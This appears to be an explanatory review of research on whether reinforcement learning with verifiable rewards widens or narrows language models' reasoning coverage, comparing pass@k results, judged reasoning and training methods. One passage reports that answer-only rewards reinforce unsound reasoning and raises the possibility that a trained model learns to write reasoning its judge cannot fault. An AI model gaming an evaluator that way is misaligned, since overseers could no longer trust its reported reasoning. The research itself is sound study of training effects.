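*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) introduced the term "pass@k inversion" for cases where training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k. Its explanation centres on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of tries. The model will often solve such a problem given many tries, but usually won't in a group of eight rollouts. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups contain no correct rollout, and at 0.2% the figure is 98%.

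Meanwhile, updates from easier problems can make the rare correct approach even rarer, as in the two-problem example. If that happens before training has rewarded the approach often enough, the model effectively stops producing it. This account also predicts the result of the temperature test, because extra randomness does little to help the model sample an approach whose probability is already close to zero.

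Zhou points out that exact optimization would have the opposite effect. If training could average over all possible answers, a problem with a success rate of w would end up at

w · e^β / (w · e^β + 1 − w)

where β sets how much the reward counts relative to staying close to the base model. With w = 0.01 and β = 3, the success rate rises to 17%, and for any positive β it rises on every problem that isn't already at 0% or 100%. Wu and colleagues derive the same optimum, although they describe the narrowing as a product of the objective itself. By this formula, the loss must come from the way training approximates the objective, with few samples per problem and weights shared across problems.

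As a remedy, Zhou proposes training as usual only on problems that the frozen base model solves at least once in eight tries, and using a penalty on the rest to keep the model close to the base. Zhou reports that this prevents most boundary losses, but the paper's numbers are hard to rely on. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run exactly match those of Yue and colleagues, although Zhou describes a separate run of 1,000 updates. The tables also list more lost boundary problems (654 on average) than lost problems of all kinds (201).

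### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, all these counts treat a problem as solved if the final answer is correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this overstates the base model's ability, because it can guess a short answer by luck in a thousand tries. With the 8,192 tries that Wu and colleagues allowed on AIME, even blind guessing would have a 99.97% chance of finding the correct answer.

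Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but an answer counts only if the chain of thought, meaning the written-out reasoning, is also correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, with 1,024 answers per problem. An 8B model from DeepSeek judged each chain of thought three times, and they repeated the check with two models from OpenAI. Their problem-by-problem results for the larger of those, gpt-oss-120b, give these totals when its majority verdict decides:

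| Problems solved, out of 30 | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, correct answer | 26 | 27 |
| AIME 2024, correct answer and reasoning | 15 | 23 |
| AIME 2025, correct answer | 23 | 26 |
| AIME 2025, correct answer and reasoning | 9 | 23 |

By the stricter measure, which requires sound reasoning, the trained model solved every problem that the base model solved. On one AIME 2025 problem, the base model gave the right answer 160 times, but the judge accepted none of the derivations. The trained model was right 154 times, and the judge accepted 136 of its derivations. On another problem, accepted solutions rose from 0 to 978 out of 1,024. Zero in 1,024 tries shows only that the base model's chance of success on each try is below about 0.3%, so it doesn't prove that the base model could never find these solutions. But the change is much larger than a shift in probability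 among solutions that the base model could already find easily.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does (a different β from the one above), and c the share of sound reasoning. If α is larger than β, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

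unsound reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these come to about +1.42 and −0.16, so training favours sound reasoning on average. The result assumes that the model already produces some sound reasoning, which makes it compatible with the second view.

The reward also reinforces unsound reasoning whenever it gives the right answer. On one AIME 2024 problem, the trained model answered correctly 1,010 times, but the judge accepted only 48 of those solutions. In a rerun of *DAPO*'s training, Wen and colleagues looked at problems the model had learned to answer almost perfectly. After 400 steps, typically only about 70% of the correct answers to these problems had sound reasoning. Further training on them can't fix this, because groups with only correct answers give no training signal.

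The new measure depends on the judges, a limitation that the paper acknowledges. On AIME 2025, the 8B judge's majority verdicts correlated with those of gpt-oss-120b at 0.66 for the trained model's solutions and 0.76 for the base model's. The judges also had instructions to report missing steps as flaws. This may count against the base model, whose correct solutions to *DAPO*'s training problems had a median length of 862 tokens, compared with 2,266 for the trained model. Wen and colleagues mention another possible reading, that the trained model has learned to write reasoning in which the judge finds no error.

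The advantage also doesn't appear on every benchmark or for every model. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model largely caught up even under the stricter measure, and on Minerva training brought no improvement. For Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, whose RLVR training started from a distilled model, there was no clear gap on AIME at large k.

### What the hand checks found

Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading some solutions themselves. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries and looked for at least one correct chain of thought for each. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

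For AIME 2024, they removed 12 of the 30 problems as easy to guess. Among the hardest remaining problems, they found sound reasoning for five of the base model's six, leaving out one unclear case, and for four of the trained model's six. This shows that the base model isn't merely guessing, but the difference between five and four is too small to show that it has wider coverage. Removing the easily guessed problems also excluded the cases where the objection is strongest.

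Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct, and one of them shows how much that judgment depends on the standard used. The problem describes a town of 900 residents, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. Of these four things, 437 residents own exactly two and 234 own exactly three. The task is to find how many residents own all four.

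After several failed attempts, the model sets up a valid equation:

900 = (195 + 367 + 562 + 900) − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X

The sum in brackets is 2,024, but the model writes 1,924. The next two terms add up to 905, but it writes 805. Each figure is 100 too low, so the errors cancel in the subtraction, leaving the correct equation 3X = 219, which gives X = 73. With only the first mistake, X would have been 39⅔. A reader checking the method could accept this solution, but a judge instructed to look for calculation errors should reject it.

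### Programming, where guessing is hard

Plain pass@k is more trustworthy for code, but the results still conflict. Yue and colleagues again found that the pre-RLVR models overtook the trained ones at large k. On six versions of LiveCodeBench, Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it started from. The trained model stayed clearly ahead on most versions at up to 1,024 tries. Skywork-OR1-7B also stayed ahead on version 6, and its lead there came entirely from the medium and hard problems.

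Wu and colleagues tested the same pairs with 2,048 tries and found almost no difference. On version 5, the starting model solved 203 problems, AceReason 202 and Skywork 201. On version 6, the totals were 84, 83 and 82. Different test settings may explain part of the disagreement. If they don't, the starting model needed roughly twice as many tries to catch up, and the same training counts as expanding coverage at 1,024 tries but not at 2,048.

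## Third view: training can reach new solutions if it is directed at unsolved problems

Most of the models in these comparisons were trained mainly on mathematics or programming. ProRL, which a team at NVIDIA presented at NeurIPS in 2025, tested whether longer training on more varied tasks could widen a model's coverage. The team used a version of GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The second version of the model was trained for 3,000 steps.

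ProRL kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference copy with the current model. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model moved away from its starting point, but not how far it could go. ProRL also used clip-higher and skipped problems whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong.

### Where ProRL gained and where it lost

Wu and colleagues compared the first version of ProRL with its base model at up to 16,384 tries per problem. On three Reasoning Gym tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of tries they tested. The tasks are colouring a graph of 20 points, finding the rule that transforms a row of digits, and planning how to move boxes across a grid. On nine others, the base model caught up and both models eventually solved everything. ProRL fell behind on counting animals' legs, working out family relationships and computing powers, as well as on most of the mathematics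 benchmarks. Some of the results, in percent:

| Test | Tries | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard version | 1 | 12 | 96 |
| Graph colouring, hard version | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Leg counting | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Leg counting | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
| LiveCodeBench version 5 | 2,048 | 46.4 | 43.0 |
| Minerva | 8,192 | 71.7 | 63.6 |

The leg-counting reversal is weak evidence, because the answer is a whole number that a model can guess in a thousand tries. A valid colouring or plan is much harder to guess, and ProRL kept its lead on those tasks. But guessing can't easily explain the loss on LiveCodeBench.

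Answer format doesn't fully explain the gains either. The base model often lost marks for formatting, for example by putting spaces between the letters of a palindrome, so Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more answer formats. ProRL still led on the three tasks after these changes. But ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles, so its lead doesn't show that it can solve new kinds of problem.

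### A plateau, and many more rollouts

ProRL's accuracy eventually stopped improving. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to using too few rollouts per problem and raises the number from 16 to 512.

Their explanation concerns the answers that the model doesn't sample. An update makes sampled correct answers more likely and sampled wrong ones less likely, and both changes help. But probabilities sum to one, so the update also moves every unsampled answer. If the batch earns a positive reward overall, a correct answer that happened not to appear is pushed down along with the rest. For an answer with probability p and N rollouts, the expected size of this side effect is proportional to

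p² (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.01, the factor (1 − p)ᴺ is 0.85 for 16 rollouts and 0.006 for 512. The derivation simplifies real training by covering a single update and treating each answer as one token.

Liu and colleagues continued training the 3,000-step model with both settings. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* later added a longer run, in the last row:

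| Rollouts per problem | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| 512 | 419 | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

The run with 16 rollouts and the shortest run with 512 rollouts generated similar numbers of answers, 10.4 and 11.2 million, so the difference doesn't come from sampling more in total. But at equal computing time, the larger groups raised accuracy by only 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 test problems. Liu and colleagues compared only two group sizes, and on a few benchmarks neither brought steady gains.

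The plateau was therefore not a fixed limit of the model. These scores measure accuracy, not coverage at large k, so they do not show whether the model reached new solutions.

### Training on problems that are already solved

Chen and colleagues look instead at which problems the updates come from. Suppose a problem yields one correct answer in a group of eight. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 1/8, and at that rate

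pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

The model is practically certain to solve this problem within 256 tries, so further training on it can't raise that chance much. But the training can still shift probability toward the solutions the model already produces most often and away from others, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining.

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a problem's success rate, and the true rate may be much lower. At a rate of 0.01, pass@256 is about 0.92, and at 0.001 it is about 0.23, which leaves much room for improvement. But a problem with a rate of 1/8 is about 50 times as likely to produce exactly one success in eight rollouts as a problem with a rate of 0.001. The argument therefore holds for most problems with a success, unless the training set consists mainly of very hard ones.

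Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through a set of about 7,500 problems. The share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. Average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

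A model can learn to solve new problems in training even if the total number it can solve falls. On AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, the base model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. The trained model solved 70 of these problems after two epochs and 38 after twenty. By then, it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Many of these gains may be due to luck. A problem with a success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 tries and a 72% chance of being solved in the next. Chen and colleagues calculate that luck is an unlikely explanation when a newly solved problem has at least five correct answers. Only three of the 70 early gains and three of the 38 late ones met that standard, compared with 32 of the losses.

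Their experiment with restricted training is more persuasive. When they updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower pass@256.

### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Chen and colleagues turned this finding into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k in proportion to

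k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

Since p is unknown, BBG averages this quantity over all values of p, weighted by how well each fits the observed number of successes. With k = 16, as in the main experiments, a problem with no successes in eight attempts gets about three times the weight of one with a single success and nine times that of one with two. Problems with four or more successes get no weight.

BBG builds on W-RF, an existing method that reduces the weight of correct answers so that training relies more on penalizing wrong ones. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

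| Benchmark | Base model | W-RF, 20 epochs | W-RF, 5 epochs | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept the base model's coverage while raising accuracy, which none of the standard methods in the comparison managed on all four benchmarks. The evidence that it widened coverage is much weaker. Its gains in pass@256 over the base model are at most 0.4 points on three of the benchmarks, and the 0.2-point gain on Minerva amounts to less than one problem. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30, from a single training run. Stopping W-RF after five epochs recovers much of the lost coverage without any new method.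 BBG is also less accurate than plain GRPO on MATH-500, scoring 75.6% compared with 77.5%.

If a model fails a problem in all eight attempts, standard GRPO skips the problem. BBG instead makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which raises the total probability of all other answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to a wrong answer A, 0.09 to another wrong answer B, and 0.01 to the correct answer C. If training halves the probability of A and the others grow in proportion, B rises to 0.495 and C to 0.055. The correct answer is now more than five times as likely, although the model never sampled it.

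Eliminating wrong answers can therefore make a rare solution likely enough to be sampled. But the update doesn't favor the right answer among those that remain. B and C became more likely by the same factor, so their ranking still comes from the base model. This looks more like a wider search than new reasoning, at least until the model samples a correct answer and training can reward it.

Many problems that the model fails eight times in a row are ones it can already solve with more tries. If its success rate on a problem is 5%, it will usually get no correct answer in eight tries, but its pass@256 is almost exactly 1.

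### More reliable steps make longer solutions possible

The overtraining calculation treats each problem separately, but training on one problem also changes how the model handles others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that this is how RLVR produces new abilities. If a solution needs M steps and the steps succeed independently, its success rate is the product

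p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M

If a solution has ten steps and each succeeds 50% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If training raises each step's success rate to 90%, the whole solution succeeds about 35% of the time. The model can now solve a problem that it almost always failed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

To test this, Wang and colleagues invented exercises that models could not have memorized. In one, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting from A = 0 and starting again after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

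Training raised the success rate to at least 12.5% on 22.6% of the test problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 tries. The average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%. The product of the single-step accuracies predicted success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, training made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered.

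Failing a problem 128 times is weak evidence that a model cannot solve it. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would solve the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. It would usually fail 128 times in a row, but it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. By the large-k standard that Yue and colleagues apply, some of these gains would count as raising the probability of solutions the model could already reach.

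That objection weakens as problems get longer, because making familiar steps more reliable is then enough to produce solutions that the model had almost no chance of finding before. If a solution takes 30 steps and each step has a 0.5 chance of being right, the model succeeds about once in a billion tries, which is too rare to find with any practical number of tries. Raising the chance per step to 0.9 raises the success rate to 4%, and fifty tries would then usually include a correct solution.

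This experiment also limits the overtraining argument. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so every useful update came from an exercise that the model had just solved at least once in eight tries. By Chen and colleagues' rule, none of that training should have widened coverage, yet it helped the models solve longer problems. Repeated training on solved problems can widen coverage elsewhere if the unsolved problems use the same steps. In the run that Chen and colleagues followed, the losses were larger than any such gains.

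### A benchmark of unsolved problems

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a direct test from 181 high-school-level competition problems in *MATH-Beyond*. For each problem, at least one of the open models they examined, which had at most 8 billion parameters, had failed in all 1,024 tries. They gave each trained model 1,024 tries at the problems its own base model had failed and counted how many it solved.

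| Trained model | Training | Base model's failures | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| ProRL, version 1 | RLVR | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
| ProRL, version 2 | RLVR | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RLVR | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

With additional training between versions, ProRL solved only two more problems. DeepScaleR's result is especially weak because some of the problems come from the dataset released with it, so the model had probably trained on some of them. Skywork-OR1 did best among the RLVR models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that its entropy control and higher sampling temperature let it explore more, but it also started from a larger model than the others did.

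Even these modest figures may be too high. If the base model solves a problem in 0.1% of tries, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 tries, but a 64% chance of solving the problem in a second set of 1,024. Some of the gains may therefore be luck, since the base model was not given a second set of tries for comparison. The benchmark also can't measure losses, because it contains only problems that the base model failed. In the broader count by Wu and colleagues, Skywork-OR1-7B lost more than three times as many problems as it gained.

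The distilled models did far better, as in the earlier comparisons. This evidence suggests that current RLVR lacks a way to find that reasoning without a teacher.

### The same kind of reward with a different algorithm

If a correctness reward inevitably narrowed a model, changing the algorithm wouldn't help. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, tested this by replacing GRPO with evolution strategies. The trainer makes 32 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies' answers. It then updates the original weights θ to

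θ + α · (1/32) Σ zᵢ εᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i, zᵢ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the size of the update. Noise that improved the answers pulls the weights towards it, and noise that made them worse pushes them away. No individual token gets credit or blame.

Ba and colleagues matched the two methods for computing effort. They trained the first three models below on GSM8K and tested them on six varied tasks. The fourth trained on harder problems and took four mathematics tests. The cells give average pass@1 and pass@32, in percent:

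| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

Evolution strategies had the highest average pass@32 for all four models. Ba and colleagues tracked entropy in one run, where it fell substantially under GRPO but changed little under evolution strategies. The narrowing therefore depends at least partly on how GRPO turns rewards into updates.

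However, the gains over the starting models are small, and 32 tries is far below the range that most of the dispute is about. Evolution strategies also improved accuracy less than GRPO did, and slightly reduced it for the 7B model, so they may have preserved coverage partly by changing the models' behaviour less. Training the fourth model with evolution strategies and then GRPO gave 52.3% at one try and 79.2% at 32, which is close to GRPO's accuracy and better than its coverage. The same sequence gave the Llama model a pass@32 of 76.5%, lower than GRPO alone.

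### What proofs of open problems can show

The experiments supporting the third view use open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Much stronger AI systems have since proved long-open theorems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

The people who built these systems could not have supplied the finished proofs as training examples, so the systems can produce mathematics that is new to the world. This ability could come from pretraining, from reinforcement learning, or from generating a huge number of attempts and keeping one that passes a proof checker, which can work even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. To credit reinforcement learning, a laboratory would have to compare the system with its base model, giving both the same problem, tools and number of attempts.
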